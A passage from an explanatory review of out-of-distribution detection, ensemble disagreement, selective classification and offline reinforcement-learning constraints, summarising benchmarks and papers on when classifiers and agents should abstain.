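They found a similar problem with text. A language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. This is weaker evidence of harm because the collection uses the same three labels as the training data, so many of the model's answers may have been right.

All these scores come from single networks, so they don't show how often a whole version space agrees about an unseen class.

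### When an unseen class has familiar features

Distance measures have the same problem as in the rabbit example, but on a larger scale. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance in the network's features separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had never required the network to tell the two apart.

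A linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures provided an estimate of the best result that any distance measure could achieve. A real detector has no unfamiliar pictures to train on. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet's categories from unseen ones. With the largest network, its AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect.

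Detection also depends on which features are used. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished the unfamiliar pictures, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for unseen ImageNet categories made textures and wildlife photographs harder to detect, so a designer would have to know which unfamiliar inputs to expect before choosing the features.

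A model that fits the familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, familiar and unfamiliar numbers follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model with the correct centre for the familiar data assigns the same density to −2 and 2, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred far below 0 fits the familiar data terribly but assigns lower density to larger numbers, which raises the AUROC to about 0.92. The second model does better only because the unfamiliar numbers happen to be larger.

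Combining the tests did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues added a normalised confidence score to a normalised distance score. This helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections. If a network computes the same features for a dog as for a cat, it also gives them the same confidence, because it computes confidence from those features.

Larger networks and more varied pretraining did help. Detection of the unseen ImageNet categories improved sharply for networks whose pretraining had included the larger collection those categories came from, so the categories were not really new to those networks.

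Some bad scores come simply from a flawed benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" pictures included a category the network had been trained on. Removing that category raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as a correctable flaw in one benchmark, separate from the problem Li and colleagues describe.

### More familiar data, less disagreement

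Like confidence, disagreement among hypotheses only concerns the choice among known labels, although it can reveal what the data leave open about that choice. Suppose the learner that sorts by weight sees a 6.5 kg cat and a 7 kg dog. The disputed range shrinks from 5 kg to 0.5 kg, so the learner queries less often, even though the new examples contain no information about aeroplanes.

Li and colleagues observed the same effect. They took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a final linear layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They estimated a range of plausible weights for this layer to measure disagreement among them. As they added training data, this range narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, until it was close to a single network's.

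When a classifier's only labels are aeroplane, dog and truck, more pictures of those three can't bring it closer to the right answer about a horse. Fading disagreement among its hypotheses is therefore a problem here, though not for a café bill, which has a correct total. This experiment used only three categories and an approximate range of weights, but the argument doesn't depend on those details.

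### What ordinary ensembles do

Early results with ensembles were more encouraging. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. After training on handwritten digits, the ensemble was much less certain about letters than about new digits, and its uncertainty about letters grew as they added networks. They found similar effects when they trained on house numbers and tested on animals and vehicles, and when they trained on dog breeds and tested on other ImageNet categories.

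The examples also include the failure that critics predict. The networks agreed most strongly on the letter I and on some J's, which look like a 1, so disagreement missed the letters most easily mistaken for digits. The networks disagreed more about letters that did not resemble any digit.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) helps explain why an ensemble may agree when it shouldn't. It analyses linear models with more weights than training examples, such as the café learner that has seen one coffee and one sandwich but no saffron. Training never changes the learner's price for saffron, so each model in the ensemble keeps its starting price, and the models seem to agree only because those starting prices were similar. If the starting prices have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the plausible prices have a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble's variance is 10,000 times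 too small.

An ensemble can also fail to recognise a known class if it has seen too few examples of it. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), a paper on recognising types of aircraft, describes a rare type that every member of an ensemble consistently mistakes for a more common one. Disagreement is then close to zero, even though the members agree because they lack data on the rare type. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks for graph-structured data made very similar predictions, including on shifted inputs where their errors grew.

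*Position* (2026) points out that the usual measure of disagreement also has a maximum, set by the number of networks. Once five networks confidently give five different labels, the score can't rise further, however strange the input. The paper recommends also estimating how plausible the input is given the training data, which is in effect a familiarity test.

### Teaching an ensemble to disagree about new classes

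Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, use unlabelled inputs to create the disagreement that ordinary ensembles lack. They imagine a hospital that diagnoses X-rays automatically and checks at the end of each week for a new disease. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Collect a batch of unlabelled inputs, some of which may belong to new classes.
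3. Make a copy of the classifier, give the whole batch one of the known labels, and train the copy further on the labelled data and the batch together.
4. Stop when the copy's accuracy on separate familiar inputs starts to fall.
5. Repeat with other labels to get an ensemble of two or more copies.
6. For each new input, compute the average difference between the copies' outputs, and report the input as new if this exceeds a threshold.

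The difference in the last step is the total variation distance. If one copy assigns 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", and another assigns them 20% and 80%, the distance is 0.7.

Suppose the batch contains cats, dogs and aeroplanes. One copy is trained to label them all "cat" and another to label them all "dog". For a dog, the label "cat" conflicts with thousands of correctly labelled dogs, and networks tend to learn such conflicting labels late in training. An aeroplane causes no such conflict, so the copies learn its false labels early. If training stops in between, both copies still classify the dog correctly but give the aeroplane different labels. Țifrea and colleagues prove that such a stopping point exists for simple two-layer networks and data in well-separated clusters of similar size.

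The method was tested on a standard image collection, with half the categories treated as known and the other half as new. Half of each unlabelled batch came from the new categories. The table shows the AUROC on separate test pictures. The middle column gives the results for a classifier trained to tell the batch from the training data.

| Collection split in half | Ordinary ensemble | Batch classifier | Regularized disagreement |
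|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

On a set of medical tests with unseen diseases, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best alternative. The gain seems to come from the training and not just from a better way of scoring disagreement. When Țifrea and colleagues applied their disagreement score to an ordinary ensemble on the split CIFAR-10 data, the ensemble's AUROC stayed at 0.80.

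The error rates are still high for practical use. With a threshold that caught 95% of pictures from the new CIFAR-10 categories, the method accepted only 57% of familiar pictures, compared with 39% for the ordinary ensemble. A hospital with similar results would send 43% of its ordinary X-rays for review.

This method also differs from ambiguity-based deferral because the copies disagree after their designers give them false labels for the batch, so their disagreement doesn't show that the training data leave an answer open. The method is more like a familiarity test that uses the known labels to make a finer comparison. Țifrea and colleagues report that it can also flag slightly corrupted pictures of familiar categories, which a good classifier might still label correctly. The learner would therefore hold back on some harmless unfamiliar inputs, which deferring on disagreement was supposed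 to avoid.

The method also needs time and several examples of the new class. Țifrea and colleagues say it doesn't suit real-time detection or very rare outliers, so it might find an outbreak at the end of the week but miss the first patient.

### Adding "none of the above"

The obvious repair is to let each hypothesis answer "neither" as well as "cat" or "dog", so that one of them can be right about the aeroplane. It is hard to decide where the hypotheses may use the new label, because the training data contain no examples of it.

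Suppose the learner that sorts by weight also considers hypotheses that can answer "neither" at any weight missing from the training data. It now defers on the aeroplane, which could be a dog or neither. But it also defers on a 4.2 kg cat if the nearest training cats weigh 4.1 and 4.3 kg, because "neither" could cover the gap between them. The learner can answer only for weights it has already seen, just as it would if it considered every possible function.

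Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied which assumptions let a learner that has seen only familiar inputs tell them from unfamiliar ones. They first assume only that the two kinds don't overlap, and prove that this isn't enough. If a share α of new inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α). When α is 10%, that limit is 9%, barely better than the 10% error rate from treating every input as familiar.

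The proposed procedure accepts an input only if it is familiar under every possibility that fits the training examples. This applies ambiguity-based deferral to the question of whether an input is known or new. Suppose the designer assumes that unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a distance τ from familiar ones. Then anything within τ of a training example must be familiar, and anything farther away could be new. If τ is 2 kg, the procedure accepts exactly the weights within 2 kg of a training example, just as the familiarity rule does.

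The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a version of open-space risk that uses the same region, the balls of a fixed radius around the training examples.

Disagreement about the known labels still matters inside the accepted region. A 6 kg animal lies within 2 kg of a training cat, but the cut-off between cats and dogs could be above or below 6 kg, so the learner asks which it is. The repaired rule therefore amounts to testing for both unfamiliar inputs and disagreement among hypotheses. It also gives a version of the conservative concept, built from unambiguous cases, that Taylor and colleagues hoped for. But the designer has to supply τ, and the rule can fail, as it does with the rabbit, if the assumption behind τ is false.

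If the learner can assume that the familiar inputs form a single region without holes or dents, it can accept everything between its training examples. This works when each input is a single measurement, but Garov and Chaudhuri show that it can fail with two or more. In their example, nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle, so a new one almost always falls just outside the shape formed by joining the training points. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also prove several impossibility results for detecting unseen classes, but note that some of the conditions may not hold in practice.

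The repair also makes the learner defer on some inputs with familiar labels. If "neither" could begin anywhere beyond the training data, the learner must defer on a 60 kg mastiff as well as on the aeroplane. It no longer answers the unfamiliar inputs on which its original hypotheses agreed and were right. The designer can avoid this if every possible label is known. A machine that reads digit-only postcodes has a complete list of labels, so it can leave out "none of the above" and classify oddly written digits when its hypotheses agree. A hospital can't list every disease that might appear, so its learner still needs "none of the above".

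### Training the extra class on examples

Designers can also collect examples of "anything else" and train the classifier to put them in an extra class. A related method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain about such examples. Li and colleagues tested an extra class with a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines. They trained it on cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", then tested it on the other CIFAR-100 categories. The extra class worked well for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but the network did not reliably put hamsters and mice in it because they are closer to porcupines.

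Li and colleagues, like Valdenegro-Toro, conclude that the examples must represent the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. They consider this unrealistic for self-driving cars, which keep encountering new kinds of objects.

Recent language models can choose "none of the above" without special training, but they seem to have a similar weakness. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists with every correct choice removed. The models selected "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time when the remaining choices were random, but only 7% to 37% of the time when the questions were about European Court of Human Rights cases and the wrong choices were plausible. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos and found that removing the correct answer hardly reduced the models' confidence in the option they chose.

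Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, asked eight models to identify crops, pests and diseases, and sometimes left the right answer off the list. With plausible options, most models chose a wrong one more often than "None of the above". With implausible options, the models rejected the list more often, but they did so whether or not it contained the right answer, which is a reason to doubt even some of the correct refusals.

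Some tasks allow a more specific repair, because the designer can describe the missing classes. For example, a program that reads handwritten words can recognise a word it has never seen if it is given its spelling. In *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning*, Chew, Chanda and colleagues (2026) start from an existing program that identified about 93% of words from its training vocabulary but only 77% of new ones, because it tended to mistake new words for familiar ones. They added an ensemble of small classifiers that vote on whether a word is from the training vocabulary, and they treat the word as familiar only if the share of votes in favour passes a threshold well above half. The program then searches only the familiar words or only the new ones. This improved accuracy on new words by more than 20% in relative terms compared with established methods. It works because the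 program has a list of possible new words, whereas the cat-dog classifier has no list of everything that is neither a cat nor a dog.

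## Changed appearance and changed meaning as grounds for refusal

A hospital's scans may stop resembling its classifier's training data because the hospital buys a new scanner or because a new disease appears. A novelty test may reject the scans in either case. If only the scanner has changed, one of the classifier's labels is still correct for a tumour and the classifier may well choose it, but none of its labels is correct for the new disease.

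Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give a formula for each case. *Covariate shift*, such as the new scanner, means

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x),

where x is an input, y is its label, and "train" and "test" refer to the data before and after the change. Some inputs become more or less common, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Semantic shift, such as the new disease, means

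Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅,

so the labels that apply after the change include none of the training labels.

The formula for covariate shift describes how inputs relate to their true labels, so the classifier could still be wrong about every scan from the new machine. The formula also assumes that the labels carry over to that machine. If the training data include no scans from it, they can't confirm this, and only someone who knows about scanners can. The important difference for ambiguity-based deferral is that realizability can still hold with a new scanner but not with a new disease.

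Real changes often affect both appearance and meaning. A second hospital may have a different scanner and also diseases that the first never saw. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the two kinds of shift can be entangled. The distinction also depends on what the labels mean. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier that has learned to tell dogs from vehicles and then sees a cat. The cat belongs to a new class if the labels mean "dog" and "vehicle", but to a familiar class with a new appearance if they mean "animal" and "vehicle", and the training pictures fit both readings.

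Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that what counts as an anomaly depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but an object recognition system should still recognise the bed. They want classifiers to cope with changes in irrelevant features, such as the camera or the image compression, and to flag only changes in features relevant to the task. In their view, wanting a classifier to be less sure of an object in an unusual setting amounts to wanting a biased classifier. By this standard, an object classifier should label a cow on sand "cow", although a classifier that sorts by background would do better to refuse.

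### What detectors react to

Researchers used to test detectors mainly by training a classifier on one collection of pictures and treating other collections as unfamiliar. Ahmed and Courville showed that a model with no information about shapes can do well on such tests. They fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the colour values of single pixels in CIFAR-10. They scored this model by *average precision*, which is roughly the share of flagged pictures that are really unfamiliar, averaged over different thresholds. It scored between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of five common tests, and 58% on the fifth.

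They then left out one CIFAR-10 category at a time, so that the unfamiliar pictures came from the same collection as the familiar ones. The pixel model's score fell to 11.2%, barely above the 10% or so that guessing would give. A threshold on a trained classifier's confidence scored 34.9%, which is better but still poor.

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) tests changes in appearance and meaning separately, using photographs and sketches of many kinds of object. The familiar data were photographs of some of the categories. Sketches of the other categories, which differed in both appearance and meaning, were the easiest to detect as unfamiliar, followed by sketches of the familiar categories and then photographs of the other categories. A benchmark whose unfamiliar pictures differ in both ways can therefore make a method seem better at detecting new objects than it is.

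To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues built a collection of 31,807 photographs in 637 categories that are not among ImageNet's usual 1,000. The photographs come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's own, so they look much like the familiar ones. The table shows how well four detectors tell these new categories from known ones, measured by AUROC and averaged over 13 networks. In the last two columns, the known categories appear in a changed style, and a good detector should still treat them as more familiar than the new categories.

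| Detector | Known categories as ordinary photographs | In other artistic styles | As sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| ViM (features and category scores) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Nearest-neighbour distance was larger for a sketch of a known object than for a photograph of an unknown one in about three pairs out of four. On ordinary photographs, none of the eight other detectors in the study beat confidence by even one percentage point.

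Three newer detectors reacted more strongly to a change of style than to a new category, even when Yang and colleagues compared groups of pictures that were equally far from ImageNet, as measured by a separate network. Distance from the training data therefore does not seem to fully explain the reaction to style. Zooming in on an ostrich also lowered ViM's familiarity rating, though the classifier remained 98% confident in the right answer. ViM rated the picture as more familiar than 99% of the photographs of new categories before the zoom, but only 62% of them afterwards.

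They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar inputs, so a detector should do no better or worse than guessing. This was true for the photographs of new categories, but the detectors rated blurred pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the detectors' sensitivity to appearance therefore doesn't come from training.

These results count against novelty-based abstention as usually implemented, because the detectors tend to refuse pictures that have a correct label and accept pictures that have none. They may behave differently on other kinds of data. For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports that confidence consistently did better than density at detecting topics left out of training.

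Detectors also detect some changes in appearance better than others. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using pictures without ink marks, then tested detectors on pictures with ink marks. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the 40 detectors tested did worse when a mark or object differed in colour from the part of the picture that the classifier relies on. The researchers also recoloured the colour charts in some pictures to check that the colour itself was responsible.

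They explain the effect in detectors based on internal features by the large variation in colour among the training features. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary widely, so a large change in colour can add little to it. Removing those directions reduced the effect for several detectors. Anthony and colleagues count the ink as a good reason for refusal because such marks make the classifier less accurate. A detector that ignored changes in appearance would be making a mistake here.

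### Counting needless refusals

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) penalise detectors for reacting to changes in appearance. Their *full-spectrum* benchmarks add blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of known categories to the familiar test data, and count refusing one as an error. They argue that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something new, and that refusing it wastes the classifier's ability to recognise it.

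Most detectors lost more than ten percentage points of AUROC on the harder ImageNet comparisons. The detector based on the classifier's confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, which first groups the categories, dropped least, from 0.729 to 0.662. The best result on the harder comparisons was 0.697, from a network trained with AugMix, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. A classifier built on DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large unlabeled image collection, did better than an ordinary classifier in every comparison.

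The same experiments give a reason to doubt the penalty. The standard classifier correctly labelled 76% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 54% of the full-spectrum set of familiar pictures, so many of the refusals that the benchmark counts as errors would have prevented wrong answers.

Newer detectors have their own weaknesses even on standard benchmarks, which leave out the changes in appearance. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) compared detectors that adjust a network's internal features before scoring them. A leading method, ASH-S, had an AUROC of 0.897 with one ImageNet network but 0.227 with a network of a newer design, which means it usually ranked familiar and unfamiliar pictures the wrong way round. ASH-S relies on a ratio that works properly only if no feature is negative, and many newer networks have negative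 features. Their own method was steadier, with AUROCs of 0.866 and 0.815, but with the newer network it still accepted 55% of unfamiliar pictures when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

### Training a network to be unsure

Outlier exposure tries to improve detection by changing the classifier itself. During training, the network also sees foreign pictures and learns to spread its confidence evenly over the known labels. The training minimises

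(error on familiar pictures) + α × (departure from even confidence on foreign pictures).

With ten labels, the ideal output for a foreign picture is 10% for each.

Li and colleagues tested how outlier exposure affects accuracy under covariate shift. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, setting α to 0.5 and taking the foreign pictures from 597 other categories. They tested both networks on two other collections of pictures in the same categories as CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on the changed pictures by over 10%. It improved detection of most unfamiliar collections, but not of handwritten digits, which look quite different from the foreign pictures used in training.

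An ordinary test might not reveal this drawback, which would appear when the camera changed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on familiar pictures only from 95.1% to 94.6% and raised the AUROC on the harder unfamiliar collections from 0.880 to 0.948. A designer who looked only at these figures would probably adopt the method.

Li and colleagues conclude that designers must choose deliberately between coping with a shift and detecting it. Designers usually want a network's output to stay the same when only an object's appearance changes. If they succeed, the output can't also signal that the appearance has changed.

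Their experiment used one small type of network and one collection of foreign pictures, so other systems may lose more or less accuracy. Some methods improve the detection of new classes without reducing accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AugMix raised accuracy on the full-spectrum set of familiar pictures from 54.4% to 57.5%, and the AUROC of confidence from 0.608 to 0.631. Ahmed and Courville trained networks to predict how far a picture had been rotated as well as what it showed. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.0% to 96.8%, and average precision on the left-out category from 34.9% to 40.2%. These methods encourage the network to learn more about the objects, whereas outlier exposure trains it to give low confidence to whatever looks foreign.

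### Judging a refusal by the answer it prevents

Researchers still disagree about whether a detector should flag a changed appearance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that covariate shifts should be detected because they can make a network unreliable. Its tests count flagging such pictures as correct, while the full-spectrum benchmarks count it as an error, and neither checks whether the classifier's answer was right.

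Two 2023 papers argue for making that check the standard: *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need*, by Joris Guérin and colleagues, and *A call to reflect on evaluation practices for failure detection in image classification*, by Paul Jaeger and colleagues. Yang and colleagues describe a good system under this approach as one that accepts the inputs its classifier gets right and refuses the rest, wherever they came from. The table compares this standard with two others.

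| Scan | Refuse anything unfamiliar | Refuse only new diseases | Refuse only errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner, right answer | answer | answer | answer |
| Old scanner, wrong answer | answer | answer | refuse |
| New scanner, right answer | refuse | answer | answer |
| New scanner, wrong answer | refuse | answer | refuse |
| New disease | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 scans. It gets 14 wrong of the 700 from the old scanner, 60 of the 200 from a new scanner, and all of the other 100, which show a new disease. A perfect detector of anything unfamiliar refuses 300 scans, including 140 that the classifier would have got right, and lets 14 errors through. A perfect detector of new diseases refuses 100 and lets 74 errors through. A perfect detector of errors refuses 174 and lets none through.

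*TrustLoRA* (2025) adopts the same standard and criticises detectors of new classes for accepting misclassified inputs from known classes. It adds that these mistakes are hard to catch under covariate shift, because known classes whose appearance has changed are hard to distinguish from unknown ones.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that answers all the inputs it would get right before any it would get wrong. If a classifier that answers everything has accuracy a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

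1 if c ≤ a, and a/c otherwise.

In the hospital example, a is 82.6%. A system that refuses everything unfamiliar has 70% coverage and 98% accuracy, while the ideal accuracy at that coverage is 100%. A system that refuses only new diseases has 90% coverage and 91.8% accuracy, which is the ideal at that coverage. Comparing a system's accuracy with the ideal therefore shows whether it refuses the right inputs first, but the designer still has to decide how many to refuse.

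Rabanser and Papernot found that rescaling a classifier's confidence does little to close the gap between its performance and the ideal, because rescaling rarely changes which inputs the classifier refuses first. They also found that a shift in the data separately widens the gap.

According to Yang and colleagues, the 2023 papers and two others that used this standard all concluded that recent detectors had not improved on simple confidence. Yang and colleagues' later test gave the same result, with confidence having the highest AUROC in all five comparisons when they counted every wrong answer as a reason to refuse. With ordinary photographs and their new categories, confidence scored 0.869, against 0.659 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.550 for nearest-neighbour distance. When sketches of known categories replaced the ordinary photographs, the scores were 0.768, 0.510 and 0.472.

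They also examined Max-Logit, a detector that uses the largest category score before rescaling. It was slightly better than confidence at telling known categories from new ones, but worse at catching errors. It ranked the new categories almost exactly as confidence did, and its advantage came from rating misclassified pictures of known categories as more familiar. This helps on a test for new categories but makes the system more likely to give a wrong answer.

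### Errors that nobody can measure beforehand

Defenders of novelty detection can reply that a benchmark includes correct labels for the new inputs, but a designer usually doesn't have them. A confidence threshold that keeps the error rate at 2% on the old scanner might allow 30% on the new one, and the confidence scores might not reveal the increase, so it is safer to refuse the new scans. Monitors such as Detectron and D3M can warn of a problem without labels, but they test whole batches rather than individual inputs.

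Under the error standard, a system must still recognise new classes, because any answer it gives about a new disease counts as an error. Confidence did best in these tests, but it often misses new classes.

People may also want to know that an input is new even when the classifier labels it correctly. Ahmed and Courville give the example of naturalists who upload photographs to identify species. They want a possible new species to prompt a request for expert help, and finding undiscovered species is one of the aims. A classifier whose only labels were "snake" and "lizard" could correctly call an undiscovered snake a snake, and the discovery would go unnoticed. Ahmed and Courville also mention laboratories that look for new strains of pathogens. Because such finds are rare and important, they care more about catching them than about avoiding false alarms.

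Supporters of the error standard can answer that the system should not refuse here, but say "snake" and warn that the animal looks unfamiliar. This is safe only if there is some reason to trust the answer.

When a hospital gets a new scanner, it can refuse the new scans at first and have a radiologist label a random sample of them. It can then check whether the classifier is accurate enough on those scans for its answers to be accepted. For a new disease, labelling cases can't justify accepting the classifier's answers, because its answers on those cases will all be wrong until someone adds the missing label and retrains it.

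## Learning to act from recorded data

A hospital's classifier can leave a doubtful scan to a radiologist, but a program that sets a patient's medication every day has to choose something each time, and even giving nothing has consequences. *Reinforcement learning* is the study of programs, called agents, that learn to make such series of choices. Most agents learn by trial and error. In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent can't try anything and has only a fixed record of what others did and what happened next. It still needs a way to handle choices that the record doesn't contain. Researchers have built and compared versions of both rules for this, one based on disagreement among hypotheses and the other on unfamiliar inputs.

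### Why untried actions look attractive

The field uses a few standard terms:

- A *state* is the situation the agent faces, such as a patient's condition today.
- An *action* is what the agent does, such as giving a dose. A number called the *reward* scores each result.
- A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the record, such as the habits of a hospital's doctors.
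- The *value function* Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A reward t steps later counts γ^t as much, where γ is slightly below 1.

Each entry in the record holds a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The agent learns by moving its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the action its policy would take next. It then changes the policy to favour actions with high estimates. But π(s′) may be an action that nobody took in that state, and then nothing in the record corrects its estimated value.

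The errors can do harm even if they average zero. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5, and the agent picks that one. It then copies the overestimate into the values of earlier states. With γ at 0.99, an error of 1.5 at every step adds up to about 150. An agent that learned by trial would discover its mistake by taking the action, but an offline agent can't try actions while it learns.

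In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same growing record, but only one of them chose the recorded actions. The other agent did much worse in every trial. An agent trained on an expert's record soon came to prefer actions the expert had not taken. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that a larger record doesn't solve the problem.

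### Keeping to recorded actions

A *support constraint* keeps the agent to actions that the record contains for similar states. This is novelty-based abstention applied to actions.

For example, suppose doctors gave similar patients doses of 1, 2 and 4 equally often, and the drug reached levels of 10, 20 and 40 in their blood. The target is 30. Under a strict support constraint, the agent can give 2 or 4, each of which misses the target by 10, but it can't give 3.

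Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains one network to imitate the recorded actions. This network proposes several actions for the current state, a second network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ is equivalent to imitation when there is one proposal and no adjustment, and to ordinary reinforcement learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. In the dose example, the agent could not reach dose 3 from 2 or 4 if Φ were 0.5. It could if Φ were 1, but it could then also choose doses 0 and 5.

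The theory behind BCQ gives a good reason to keep strictly to recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, an agent can compute a policy's value correctly for every possible reward function only if the policy keeps to recorded pairs of state and action. The best such policy is also at least as good as the behaviour policy from any recorded state, provided the record follows each sequence of events to its end. But the proof treats every pair separately, so the agent can't infer anything about dose 3 from doses 2 and 4. The hypotheses then disagree about every unrecorded pair, so an agent that defers when they disagree would be just as strict.

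BCQ did well on imperfect records. In one test, the records came from an expert controlling a simulated robot. The expert acted at random 30% of the time, and noise was added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than the recorded behaviour because it could pick out the good actions.

Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ still stays too close to the behaviour policy. They distinguish matching its *distribution*, which means taking each action about as often as the doctors did, from matching its *support*, which means taking only actions the doctors took reasonably often. An agent that matched the distribution would give doses 1, 2 and 4 a third of the time each and miss the target by 13.3 on average. One that matched the support could always give dose 2 and miss by 10. Their method, BEAR, looks for the policy with the highest estimated value among those that satisfy

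π(a | s) = 0 wherever β(a | s) < ε,

where β is the behaviour policy and ε is a small probability. A high ε may exclude the best action, while a low one admits actions with too few examples to judge. In practice nobody knows β exactly, so BEAR compares samples of the agent's actions with recorded ones and limits a statistical distance between them.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the idea to one extra term. Their method, TD3+BC, chooses the policy that maximises the average over the record of

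λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action and λ sets how much the estimated value counts. They report that it matched the best methods of the time and took less than half as long to run.

This term penalises distance from the average recorded action, so it isn't a true support constraint. In the dose example, the average penalty is 2.0 for dose 3, 4.3 for dose 4 and about 1,420 for dose 40, even though the record contains dose 4 and not dose 3. Allowing dose 3 is sensible here. But if recorded drivers steered left or right around an obstacle, the average of their actions leads straight into it.

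Fujimoto and Gu also found that policies trained offline were unstable. With every offline method they tested, a policy that did well on average could do very badly in some runs. They suspect that the agents drift into states the recorded data doesn't cover, which a constraint on actions alone doesn't prevent.

### A dose between the recorded ones

An agent that uses disagreement needs hypotheses about how blood levels depend on the dose. If it considers only straight lines, just one fits the record, and on that line the level is 10 times the dose. The agent can give dose 3 and expect a level of exactly 30. It would also accept dose 40 for a patient who needed a level of 400, although nobody has given a dose above 4. If the body clears the drug more slowly at high doses, the true level could be far above 400.

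Suppose the agent also considers slightly curved relationships,

level = 10d + c(d − 1)(d − 2)(d − 4),

where d is the dose and c is any number between −0.01 and 0.01. All these curves fit the three recorded doses perfectly. For dose 3, they predict levels between 29.98 and 30.02. For dose 40, their predictions run from below zero to about 930. The agent can therefore give dose 3 but has to hold back on dose 40, which is what a sensible doctor would want.

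Without the limit on c, the curves would also differ at dose 3, and the agent would again be restricted to the recorded doses.

### Penalising doubt

An agent rarely has such a neat set of curves, so researchers usually train an ensemble of neural networks instead. In two methods from 2020, the networks predict what happens after an action. The agent practises on these predictions, so it can try actions that aren't in the recorded data.

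The first, MOReL (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. An unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward forever, so it learns to avoid whatever leads there. In theory, a pair is known only if the predicted outcomes are guaranteed to be close to the true ones. The practical version instead checks how much any two networks in the ensemble disagree, as described in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

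With plenty of data and perfect planning, MOReL's policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

[2R / (1 − γ)] · E[γ^T],

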